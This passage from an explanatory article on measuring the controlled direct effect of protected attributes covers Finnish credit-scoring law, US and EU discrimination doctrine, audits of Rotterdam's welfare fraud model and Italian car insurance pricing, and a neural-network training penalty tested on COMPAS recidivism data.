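| Woman and Swedish speaker | 57 | Grant | 51 | Grant |

The CDE of being a woman on the score is 6 points for both applicants. On the decision it is 1 for A and 0 for B. An auditor who changed B's attributes one at a time would find that none of these three mattered to the decision, even though a Swedish-speaking woman of B's age and address would have got the credit. The Ombudsman's request covered this possibility. It asked the tribunal to look at gender, age, language "and their combined effect", according to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The tribunal called the lender's conduct multiple discrimination.

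The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if Svea Ekonomi disobeyed. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) reports that the company had six months to change the practice. The company announced an appeal but never brought one, so the decision is final.

### Why true statistics were no defence

The lender argued that it could treat applicants differently if it had an acceptable aim and used proportionate means. The tribunal accepted the aim, since the law itself requires lenders to check creditworthiness. But it held that creditworthiness means the individual's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets. A lender can't base its decision about an applicant solely on a model built from other people's behaviour. The tribunal said the lender should have considered income, spending, debts, assets, guarantees and employment.

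It then treated the four attributes differently. The Finnish financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2020), summarised the result for other banks, saying that gender may never affect a credit decision, that native language is a particularly reprehensible factor, and that age may be acceptable, mainly for young people. Sargeant and Magnusson report that, on residence, the lender had offered no evidence that general data about an area proved anything about one resident's ability to repay. All four attributes affected the score, but whether the law tolerated that effect depended on the attribute and on the lender's evidence, neither of which a CDE describes.

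The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act also lets a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but the lender may not give an elderly applicant's age a negative value. This is close to requiring that old age have no negative direct effect on the applicant's score.

Sargeant and Magnusson analyse the Finnish case using their own measure, conditional estimation parity. A model's estimation error is its predicted probability minus the true one. The measure requires the average error to be equal across protected groups among people with the same legitimate features, such as income and debts. This analysis fits the lender's use of residence, because the lender had no evidence that risk really differed by residence. It fits the use of gender less well, because the tribunal banned that use even though AlgorithmWatch attributes men's lower points to their higher default rate. Sargeant and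 Magnusson themselves write that direct discrimination law prohibits less favourable treatment even where a true difference in risk exists.

The US Supreme Court took the same position in employment law in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The employer had required women to pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Court held the practice unlawful because the statute protects individuals, and many women don't live longer than the average man. Under such a rule, it doesn't matter that the CDE on a prediction doesn't establish the applicant's true risk.

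### "Everything else had been the same"

The American test closest to the Finnish finding comes from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 federal appeals court decision that Pearl quotes in his 2001 paper on direct and indirect effects. The central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex, religion or national origin "and everything else had been the same".

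Pearl translates the *Carson* test into a natural direct effect (NDE) with "man" as the reference value, rather than a controlled direct effect (CDE). The two effects are equal for the Finnish applicant, because his file already holds the values he has as a man. They can differ for a woman who is refused credit, because the CDE at her own record uses her actual income, while the NDE uses the income she would have had as a man, which no file contains. Using "woman" as the reference value in her case makes them equal again. That seems the better reading of *Carson*, since a claimant complains about how an employer treated her with the qualifications she has.

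European law uses the same hypothetical. *The Latest Equality and Anti Discrimination Legal Developments Implications for Credit Scoring* (Andreeva, 2023) quotes the EU definition of direct discrimination, which occurs if one person is treated less favourably "than another is, has been or would be" in a comparable situation. Because of the words "would be", the Finnish applicant didn't have to find a woman with the same age, language and address whom Svea Ekonomi had accepted.

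### But-for causation

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex, which Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, forbids. The majority relied on but-for causation, under which an event causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test, in the majority's words, is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome may have several such causes. If two cars collide after one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, each failure may be a but-for cause of the collision. For applicant A in the table, sex and language are both but-for causes of the refusal.

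A but-for test resembles a CDE, but it gives a yes or no answer about one past event, while a CDE has a size and can be computed for any setting of the other inputs, including settings that match nobody in the case. The but-for test also doesn't specify, by itself, what happens to the consequences of the thing changed. In an accident case, the court considers how everything would have gone differently if the driver had stopped at the light, which is a total effect. The test concerns a direct effect only if there is a further instruction to keep everything else the same, such as the one in *Carson*.

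Applicant B lost 6 points because of sex, but sex alone was not a but-for cause of the refusal. Since 1991, Title VII has also let employees win by showing that sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision regardless of sex avoids damages but is still liable. An effect on a score that doesn't change the decision might therefore matter legally in an American hiring case, though that would require treating points in a formula as a motive.

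*Bostock* also shows that the result can depend on how we describe what stays fixed. The majority imagined two employees who are both attracted to men, one a man and the other a woman, and an employer who fires only the man. Justice Alito objected in dissent that these two differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. If orientation stays fixed instead, the right comparison is between a gay man and a lesbian, and this employer fires both. The same policy can therefore be written as a function with a non-zero CDE of sex, if the other input is "attracted to men or to women", or with a CDE of zero, if that input is "gay or not". The majority chose the first description because an employer can't apply the second without knowing the employee's sex. This dispute didn't arise in the Finnish system because the columns of the score already fixed what "everything else" was.

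### Direct and indirect discrimination

The cases so far concern direct discrimination (disparate treatment in American law), which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact) arises when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the person applying it can't justify it. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a shop manager who requires a minimum height from all employees so that everyone can reach the top shelves. Fewer women than men will qualify, but the rule treats a man and a woman of the same height alike, so the CDE of sex on the hiring decision is zero for every applicant.

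The zero is correct, but it barely helps a woman who wants to challenge the height rule. She needs to know how height is distributed among men and women, and she can't learn that by querying the decision rule. A CDE of height would help her a little. British courts require a causal link between the neutral rule and the disadvantage, and changing only an applicant's height would establish that the rule excluded her, rather than something else about the application. The parties would then argue about whether the rule is justified, including whether the shelves have to be that high or a step-ladder would do.

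Pearl connects the two kinds of discrimination through a proposed law that stops employers from asking about sex. If nothing else reveals an applicant's sex, any gap between men and women that remains in hiring is an indirect effect, through qualifications. Removing the attribute doesn't determine how large the gap will be. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) removed gender from a credit model in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, and its accuracy stayed the same but the shares of men and women it accepted changed.

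A zero CDE doesn't always rule out direct discrimination either, at least in Europe. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that UK courts treat the use of a criterion as direct discrimination if it corresponds exactly to a protected attribute, as with pregnancy or a state retirement age that differed for men and women. A model with no input for sex could therefore still discriminate directly through such a criterion. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes legal tests for whether an algorithm can act through such a proxy and whether it does. The classification matters in the UK because direct discrimination generally cannot be justified, however good the motive, while indirect discrimination can.

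### Audits of selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor computes each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum impact ratio.

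The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the other's, whereas the statistical parity difference subtracts them. In the loan model from the first section, a threshold of 0.50 let through 80 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, an impact ratio of 0.50, though changing an applicant's sex changed no decision. The ratio can also be 1.0 when every decision depends on the applicant's sex. At its threshold of 0.60, the shortlisting model passes only men who apply for managerial posts and women who apply for clerical ones. If half the men and half the women apply for managerial posts and the rest for clerical ones, both groups have a selection rate of 50 per cent and the impact ratio is 1.0.

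An employer could therefore publish an audit under Local Law 144 that shows no sex disparity and still lose a case under *Carson*. An audit could also show a large disparity even though the employer treated no individual differently because of sex. The audit is a reasonable first check for disparate impact, but a claim of disparate treatment needs a different calculation, which Local Law 144 doesn't require.

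### The law since 2025

Disparate-impact law in the United States comes from several sources, and recent changes have affected them unequally. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order whose stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review their regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so employees can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII. State and city laws such as Local Law 144 also remain in force, because an order to federal agencies doesn't repeal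 them.

Disparate-impact claims are less secure in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other grounds listed in *Credit discrimination is illegal*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Act doesn't expressly mention discriminatory effects, so disparate-impact claims against lenders relied on its implementing regulation and on lower courts' readings. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the Act allows such claims. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to amend the regulation so that it would no longer recognise them.

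Under the proposed text, the federal credit rule would cover only disparate treatment, so a direct-effect measure would matter more to both sides of a dispute. A non-zero CDE of sex would be strong evidence against a lender, and a CDE of zero would be a much stronger defense than it used to be, because the regulator would no longer consider unequal results. The defense would still be incomplete, since a lender who picks an input because it tracks race commits disparate treatment even if the CDE of race is zero.

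A 2004 EU directive bans both direct and indirect sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, and since 2012 insurers have not been allowed to vary premiums by sex. A newer directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, extends protection in lending to the grounds in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including sex, language and age, although lenders may offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. Much as the Finnish tribunal did, the directive also requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk and requires training data for such systems to be examined for bias, but it doesn't prescribe a measure of discrimination.

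The CDE also has a use in data protection law. In a separate case, described in the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a Finnish authority ordered the same lender to explain the logic and consequences of its automated decision to an applicant. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what such an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It suggested that telling a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be enough. For the man who wanted building materials, that explanation would have been that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

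## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model: changing one input of a deployed system

Journalists obtained Rotterdam's scoring model itself and ran it, whereas the Finnish tribunal worked from a description of a points system. The city had built the model with the consulting firm Accenture, and from 2017 to 2021 it used the scores to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. In some investigations, officials only checked bank statements and proof of address. In others, they visited people's homes and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some recipients lost part or all of their benefits because of small errors.

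In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analyse the version the city used in 2020 and 2021. It is a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine questions and trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model adds up the trees' results and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. Its 315 inputs include age, sex, district, relationships, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of the recipient, such as comments on physical appearance. The city trained it on people it had already investigated, about 12,700 judging by Braun and colleagues' counts. About half had a fraud label, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. In the city's evaluation, the model was 50 per cent more accurate at finding fraud than random selection.

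Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to share its code. According to Lighthouse's *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the city handed over the model file when it faced possible court action. It refused to release the training data, but it sent charts of each input in a web file whose source code turned out to contain the real records, without names. The journalists never received the fraud labels, so they couldn't check whether the model was equally accurate for men and women. Lighthouse published the results in March 2023 with WIRED and several Dutch outlets.

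### Changing one attribute

To test the effect of sex, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data, recorded everyone as male in one and female in the other, and scored both. This is the query procedure from the first section, and it gives the CDE of sex for every person in the data. They call it a test of "controlled statistical parity" and define it with a formula that compares men and women who share all other characteristics. Overwriting the input was a better choice than comparing matched men and women, because with 315 inputs hardly any man in the data would have had a matching woman.

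In the original data, women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's. When only sex changed, the difference grew to almost 0.02. Women's other inputs must therefore have lowered their scores relative to men's. Braun and colleagues suggest this may be because women tended to have better Dutch. In the loan example, by contrast, women's lower incomes widened the gap.

The journalists also set a cutoff at the score that the top 10 per cent of the training data exceeded. Their figures imply that 9.0 per cent of people were above it when everyone was entered as male and 11.3 per cent when everyone was entered as female, so being entered as female made a person 1.25 times as likely to exceed it. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is the average CDE on the decision. The flip rate is at least 2.3 per cent, and higher if changing the entry from male to female moved anyone below the cutoff.

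Age had a much stronger effect. Changing it in ten-year steps moved the average score between 0.45 and 0.559, with the youngest scoring highest. But only 52 people in the training data were under 27, so the scores for young recipients rest on very few examples. Failing to meet the Dutch language requirement, compared with having met it 720 days earlier, made people more than 1.5 times as likely to exceed the cutoff.

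Parents exceeded the cutoff at almost 1.7 times the overall rate. When the journalists changed the input data to make everyone a parent of one child, the rate was only 1.09 times the original, so most of the parents' excess came from other inputs correlated with having children. Recipients with financial problems also exceeded the cutoff at 1.7 times the overall rate, but that figure compares actual groups and is not a CDE.

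### Comparing whole profiles

The journalists chose combinations of characteristics, which they called archetypes. For each archetype, they gave its characteristics to everyone in the training data and counted how many people then exceeded the cutoff.

| Profile given to everyone | Share above the cutoff | Compared with the opposite profile |
|---|---|---|
| Mother with financial difficulties | not stated | almost 3 times as likely |
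| The same mother, aged 28 | more than 28% | not stated |
| Migrant man with poor Dutch, in shared housing | more than 16% | not stated |
| Migrant mother | more than 26% | more than 5 times as likely |

The migrant mother's comparison profile was a single Dutch man, who differs from her in sex, parenthood, language and more. The factor of five is therefore not the CDE of being a woman, a mother or a migrant, and it can't be divided among them without further tests. The combined difference still matters to real people, because recipients who have one of these characteristics often have several.

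Braun and colleagues also built up the profiles one characteristic at a time. When a step changes a single input, the resulting change in score is a CDE, with the other inputs held at their current values. If the inputs interact, adding the same characteristics in a different order changes the sizes of the steps but not the starting or final score.

### Effects that depend on other inputs

The journalists found that being a woman raised the average score by 0.018 among people set to have children and by 0.022 among people set to have none. Having children therefore added 0.004 less to women's average score than to men's. Women with children still had the highest average of the four combinations, because both characteristics raised the score.

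The interaction is small, but these figures are averages over everything else in the file. A decision tree may check sex only for people who gave certain answers to earlier questions. An average increase of 0.02 could mean that nearly every woman's score rises slightly, or that a few rise a lot and the rest stay the same. An auditor with the model file can plot the row-by-row differences to see which is the case, then look for what the most affected people have in common.

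### Choosing the reference people

The training data over-represented people with recorded fraud and left out most young recipients, so an average over it does not represent Rotterdam's welfare recipients as a whole. As a check, Braun and colleagues repeated their tests on synthetic records generated by a statistical model to resemble the training data. In these records, men were slightly more likely than women to exceed the cutoff, the reverse of the original data. Changing only sex still clearly raised women's scores in both datasets. The raw gap between men and women depends heavily on which people are in the data, whereas the CDE changes only to the extent that sex interacts with the other inputs.

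The cutoff also depends on the reference people. Scores were higher in the training data than among recipients generally, so the cutoff was higher too. Nearly 50 per cent of the migrant-mother records exceeded a lower cutoff meant to approximate the real one, compared with 26 per cent for the training-data cutoff. But the lower cutoff was meant for all recipients, and these records came from people the city had already investigated, so the higher figure probably overstates the share for an ordinary group of recipients.

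To estimate individual rankings, the journalists used a single reference person who had the most common value of each input. This keeps the illustration simple, but the reference person may not resemble anyone real. The CDE of sex for this person can differ from the average CDE, and it is a poor guide to the effect for a young mother with debts.

### Attributes spread over several inputs

Rotterdam's data recorded sex in a single column, and a record with only that column changed could still describe a real person. Two columns described parenthood, one for whether the recipient was a parent and another for the number of children, so changing only the first would create a parent with no children. Braun and colleagues found more than 130 such dependencies and changed the linked columns together. They also changed the nine district columns together, because a person lives in only one district.

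The result is then the joint effect of several inputs. It is well defined as long as the auditor states every value, but more than one set of values may be reasonable. For example, the model also had an input for the recipient's age when their first child was born. An auditor who changes a childless man of 50 to a father must choose an age for this input, such as 20 or 45, and the score may depend on that choice. Even when the inputs don't contradict each other, some combinations are unlikely, such as a recipient over 60 with a young child.

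Testing one column at a time can also understate an attribute's effect. The column for being single had little effect on the score, but the length of the current or most recent relationship did affect it, so changing only the first would suggest that relationships hardly mattered. About 20 inputs concerned language. Changing the language requirement multiplied the chance of exceeding the cutoff by more than 1.5, while changing the measures of Dutch proficiency together multiplied it by 2.22.

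### Small changes near the cutoff

Whether an effect of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 is negligible depends on how many people have scores just below the cutoff. Rotterdam ranked its recipients and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores, though it might skip people it had investigated the year before. Braun and colleagues assumed that anyone in the top 10 per cent, or about 3,000 people, was likely to face an investigation. To turn scores into ranks, they generated 30,000 random scores from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation the city had given them.

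The same method with an invented mean of 0.45 and standard deviation of 0.10 shows what adding 0.02 does to three people.

| Score | Rank | Rank after adding 0.02 | In the top 3,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 15,000 | 12,600 | No, before or after |
| 0.57 | 3,450 | 2,420 | Only after |
| 0.70 | 190 | 100 | Yes, before and after |

The first person moves up the most places but notices nothing, while the second becomes a likely target for investigation. About 1,200 people in this example are no more than 0.02 below the cutoff, so the increase would be enough to bring each of them to it.

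A ranking also makes each decision depend on other people's scores. If changing one man's recorded gender to female moves him into the top 3,000, somebody else drops out. If every recipient were recorded as female and the city ranked them again, it would still select 3,000. Braun and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the cutoff fixed while they changed the data, so their shares describe what would happen to each person if only that person's record changed.

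### The response in Rotterdam

The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. It had also decided that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, though it pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. Its code included a script to check whether groups such as women were over-represented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script. Even if used, it would have measured differences between groups, not the effect of sex alone.

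Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, had already warned in 2021 that the algorithm could produce biased results. According to an answer to parliamentary questions in the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the city replied that the model estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect fraud. That distinction is correct, but a high score still led to an investigation. After the journalists published their findings, the local councillor Serkan Soytekin proposed that the city state explicitly that these re-examinations were not fraud investigations.

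*Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes Rotterdam's old algorithm as out of use since the beginning of 2022. The City of Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) covers the pilot phase of a new algorithm for re-examinations, and in July 2023 a councillor asked about the privacy regulator's objections to it.

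A new algorithm trained on the same investigation records could learn the same patterns. Braun and colleagues point out that recorded fraud may be higher in some groups because those groups commit more fraud, or because past investigations concentrated on them. A CDE can't show which explanation is true, because it measures only how the model uses an input.

### Car insurance quotes in Italy

Most auditors never get access to the model file. In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) studied insurers' pricing by entering details of invented drivers on a popular comparison website. They requested quotes for all 2,160 permitted combinations of sex, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, annual mileage and claims history. Over 17 days in July 2020, they collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

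The EU bans insurers from pricing by sex, and in 2014 Italy's insurance regulator asked insurers to stop using country of birth as well. Fabris and colleagues therefore tested for "fairness through unawareness", which requires the CDE of the protected attribute to be zero at every setting of the other inputs. Galhotra and colleagues' definition of causal fairness has the same requirement.

Prices on a live website can change for unrelated reasons, such as an update or an experiment on customers. Fabris and colleagues therefore requested quotes for the 12 combinations of sex and birthplace for each driver in random order and close together in time. They also repeated some requests exactly, to see how much quotes for identical drivers differed. The table shows the differences in the average of the five cheapest quotes.

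| Change | Median difference | Middle 90% of differences | Within €5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome, not Milan | €7 | −€202 to €240 | 5% |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | €53 | −€50 to €331 | 6% |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | €39 | −€86 to €225 | 9% |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | €84 | −€48 to €521 | 5% |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | €78 | −€60 to €437 | 6% |
| Woman, not man | €0 | −€173 to €187 | 39% |
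| No change (repeated request) | €0 | −€6 to €11 | 89% |

Being born outside Milan usually raised the price. The surcharge for Laos is hard to explain with accident statistics, because only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy. Sex did not consistently raise or lower the price, but prices differed by more than €5 in 61 per cent of the pairs, compared with 11 per cent of the repeated requests. Sex therefore affected individual prices, but its effects cancelled out on average, as in the shortlisting example.

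Some of these effects came from missing quotes rather than higher ones. Fabris and colleagues looked at the 5 per cent of pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote compared worst with the man's. In 84 per cent of these pairs, the company that gave the man his cheapest quote did not appear on the woman's results page. The CDE on the cheapest available price therefore depends partly on whether each company makes an offer, which a study of one company's price formula would leave out.

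To check that the website wasn't causing the birthplace effect, they also collected 288 quotes directly from one insurer. In those quotes, being born in Ghana or Laos instead of Milan raised the price by a median of €213, and by more than €1,100 in the most extreme cases. Four of the nine companies appeared not to use sex or birthplace, so insurers can evidently set prices without them.

### Model files and queries

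Because the Rotterdam journalists had the model file, they could score any number of records, and the same record always got the same score. They also had the full list of inputs, including caseworkers' comments that no recipient could have entered on a form, and they could start from the leaked records of real people. Fabris and colleagues could change only the inputs the website asked for. They gave every combination of their chosen values equal weight, so a driver with the worst possible claims history counted as much as one with a clean record, and the medians don't describe Italian drivers as a whole.

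Queries, on the other hand, test the system that customers use. The Italian quotes were real offers, while the journalists had to simulate Rotterdam's ranking. Their file was also only one version of a model that the city retrained every year, and about 30 per cent of the inputs had changed since 2017–2018. Invented profiles can also reveal what customers can't easily see. In AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, one driver explains that they can't see what difference their birthplace makes because insurers already have their personal information through the Italian tax code.

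Outsiders can also repeat a query audit without the company's help. For *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues submitted 7,680 queries to a comparison website in January 2024. Again using the five cheapest quotes, they found that drivers born in Morocco were quoted a median of €252 more than otherwise identical drivers born in Milan, and drivers born in China €128 more. The median effect of sex was still zero. The website blocked automated collection, so the researchers had to enter some profiles by hand and drop several values from the original design, including Romania as a birthplace and 18 as an age.

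## Recidivism prediction: training a neural network to have no direct effect of race

The auditors in Rotterdam and Italy measured direct effects in systems that other people had built, but a developer can also limit a direct effect while training a model. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022) did this for race in a neural network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Their paper, *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, is also an early statement of the CDE for neural networks.

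### Two models with the same name

COMPAS is commercial software that US courts and jails use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a main sample of 6,172 people scored in 2013 and 2014, of whom 3,175 were Black and 2,103 white. Within two years, 2,809 of the 6,172 were arrested for a new offence. Among people in a slightly larger sample who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

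Researchers have since trained many models on these records, and people often call those models "COMPAS" too, though they are different from the commercial one.

| | Commercial COMPAS | Kancheti and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 137 questionnaire variables | 11 columns, including race |
| Output | Risk score from 1 to 10 | Prediction of rearrest within two years |
| Race | Not in the published formula | An input |
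| Can researchers query it? | No | Yes |

The CDE of race in the network is therefore not evidence about the commercial software. ProPublica ran a regression on the commercial scores and found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later rearrest. This figure isn't a CDE, because most of the questionnaire answers are missing from the data and the regression couldn't hold them fixed. The regression also adjusted for later rearrest, which can't be an input to a score computed beforehand.

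### The definition for a network

Kancheti and colleagues define the CDE for a network's output f in the same way as the first section. They call the input under study T and its reference value t*, divide the other inputs into mediators, Z, and the rest, W, and average over both:

average CDE = E[f(t, Z, W)] − E[f(t*, Z, W)].

They prove that this quantity is identified, meaning the available information determines its value. The proof formalises the first section's argument about classifiers. A trained network is deterministic, and no hidden variable can confound the comparison once every input is set, so the average CDE is the difference between two mean predictions.

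The paper also assumes overlap, which fails here for some rows. The network has separate indicators for African American, Asian and Native American defendants, but the sheriff's office recorded only one race per person. Setting the African American indicator to 1 for someone recorded as Asian gives that person two recorded races. Changing only one of Rotterdam's linked columns causes a similar problem.

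### Why other effects need a causal graph

As in the salary example, computing a total effect requires a causal model of how the other inputs respond to race. If police stop Black people more often, for example, being Black may lead to a longer record of prior offences, which raises the prediction further. The model consists of a causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences) and an equation for each mediator. The natural direct effect needs the same model, because it depends on the mediators' values under the reference race. Kancheti and colleagues point out that you can't determine the graph from training data, because different graphs can fit the same data equally well and imply different effects.

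Two research groups have drawn different causal graphs for the COMPAS data. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, let race influence the number of prior offences. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, include no causal path from race through prior offences. If a network takes both race and prior offences as inputs, race has an indirect effect through prior offences under the first graph but not the second. The CDE is the same under both graphs, because the auditor sets the number of prior offences directly.

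Kancheti and colleagues therefore tested natural and total effects only on simulated data with known graphs. They used the CDE for their eight real datasets, including COMPAS.

### From the CDE to a training penalty

Write A(t) for the average CDE of changing T from t* to t. Only the first of its two means depends on t, so its slope is

dA/dt = E[∂f(t, Z, W)/∂t].

The slope of the average CDE is thus the average slope of the network's output with respect to T. Since A(t*) = 0, an average CDE with zero slope everywhere must be zero everywhere, whatever the reference value. Kancheti and colleagues use this to train a network that minimises

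prediction error + λ × (1/N) Σ max(0, |∂f/∂t| − ε),

where the sum runs over the N training rows, λ is the weight of the penalty, and ε is a margin within which a slope costs nothing. They call the method CREDO. It can also push an effect towards a chosen shape, such as predicted mileage that falls as a car's weight rises, by penalising the distance from the desired slope. With zero as the target, they note, the penalty is the same as one that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017. It adds little computing time: training on a small housing dataset took 40 seconds instead of 36.

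To illustrate the penalty with an invented example, suppose the output is −0.4t + 0.5p + ctp, where t is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for others, p is the number of prior offences, and c measures how much the effect of race depends on p. The slope with respect to t is −0.4 + cp, which is also the CDE of changing t from 0 to 1 because the output is linear in t. The table gives this CDE for four defendants, with ε = 0.

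| Prior offences | Slope if c = 0.2 | Slope if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Average CDE | 0 | −0.2 |
| Penalty (average absolute slope) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With c = 0.2, the average CDE is zero because the effects cancel, but the penalty is 0.3. Reducing c to 0.1 lowers the penalty even though it moves the average CDE away from zero. The penalty reaches zero only when race has no effect for any of the four defendants. Requiring a zero penalty is therefore stricter than requiring a zero average, which is an advantage for anyone concerned with individual decisions.

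### Results on three datasets

For COMPAS, Kancheti and colleagues used a network with four layers of 16 units and kept 20 per cent of the records for testing. They compared it with an otherwise similar network trained without the penalty. The deviation in the table is the root mean square distance between the curve of average effects and zero.

| Dataset and attribute | Deviation without penalty | Deviation with penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
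|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African American | 0.055 | 0.016 | 67.90% | 67.09% |
| COMPAS, Asian | 0.092 | 0.018 | same network | same network |
| COMPAS, Native American | 0.059 | 0.011 | same network | same network |
| Medical expenditure, race | 0.02 | 0.002 | 86.27% | 86.04% |
| Law school, race | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 95.50% | 95.39% |
| Law school, gender | 0.0008 | 0.00002 | same network | same network |

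The loss of accuracy on COMPAS amounts to about 10 more wrong predictions among the roughly 1,234 people in the test set, which could easily be chance. For comparison, predicting that nobody would be rearrested would be right for about 54 per cent of all 6,172 people. The medical task is to predict which patients will need a lot of care, and the law school task is to predict which applicants are admitted. The law school network hardly used race or gender even without the penalty, so its result is weak evidence that the method works.

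Kancheti and colleagues estimated each curve from the network's output for an average row, corrected for the spread of the data, instead of scoring every person twice. A deviation of 0.016 therefore doesn't rule out larger effects on individuals that cancel in the average. The penalty discourages such effects, but they don't report how large the remaining ones were.

If a developer only wants race to have no direct effect, deleting the race columns and retraining is simpler and makes the CDE exactly zero. The penalty is more useful when the developer wants an effect that is small but not zero, or one with a particular shape. Neither method stops the network from using other inputs that carry information about race.

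This may explain why the impact ratio, which compares groups' rates of favourable predictions, barely changed for African American defendants, going from 0.82 to 0.83. It rose from 0.63 to 0.82 for Native Americans and fell from 0.95 to 0.84 for Asians, but both groups are very small. The paper defines the ratio in terms of interventions on race, but a ratio computed that way should be close to 1 when the direct effect is close to zero. The reported figures therefore probably compare the actual groups, which also differ in age and prior offences.

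Methods that equalise groups can even increase a direct effect. On data about house prices in Boston suburbs, Kancheti and colleagues compared their penalty, CREDO, with exponentiated gradient, an algorithm that trains a classifier under a fairness constraint on groups. Exponentiated gradient reduced the gap between groups from 0.86 to 0.45, but increased the direct effect of the Black share of the population from 0.10 to 0.18. CREDO reduced the direct effect to 0.00 and left a gap of 0.66. Its accuracy was 86 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for exponentiated gradient.

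### Using the slope to audit single predictions

The slope that CREDO penalises can also serve as an audit measure. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, define the prediction sensitivity of a single prediction as |∂f/∂a|, where a is the protected attribute. A high value is meant to indicate that the prediction might have been different for a member of another group. Because the slope may be low at one point and high nearby, they also propose a smoothed version, which adds random noise to the row several times and takes the largest slope.

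This measure ignores every input except the protected attribute. A later version, in *Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022), uses a second network trained to predict protected status from the inputs. It multiplies each input's absolute slope in the classifier by its absolute slope in the second network, then adds up the products. Suppose race has a slope of 0.1 in the classifier and 0.9 in the second network, and prior offences have slopes of 0.3 and 0.2. The sensitivity is 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15. If training removed the classifier's direct use of race, the 0.06 from prior offences would remain, so the later measure is not a direct effect.

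No dataset records which predictions are unfair, so Maughan and colleagues used disagreement between two classifiers as a substitute. They trained a second classifier on data in which every person appeared twice, with opposite values of the protected attribute and the same outcome, and looked for predictions on which it disagreed with the first. For race in the COMPAS data, high sensitivity identified these disagreements with an area under the curve of about 0.75 after full training. This is only a moderate result, and the test is rough because two networks can disagree for reasons unrelated to race.

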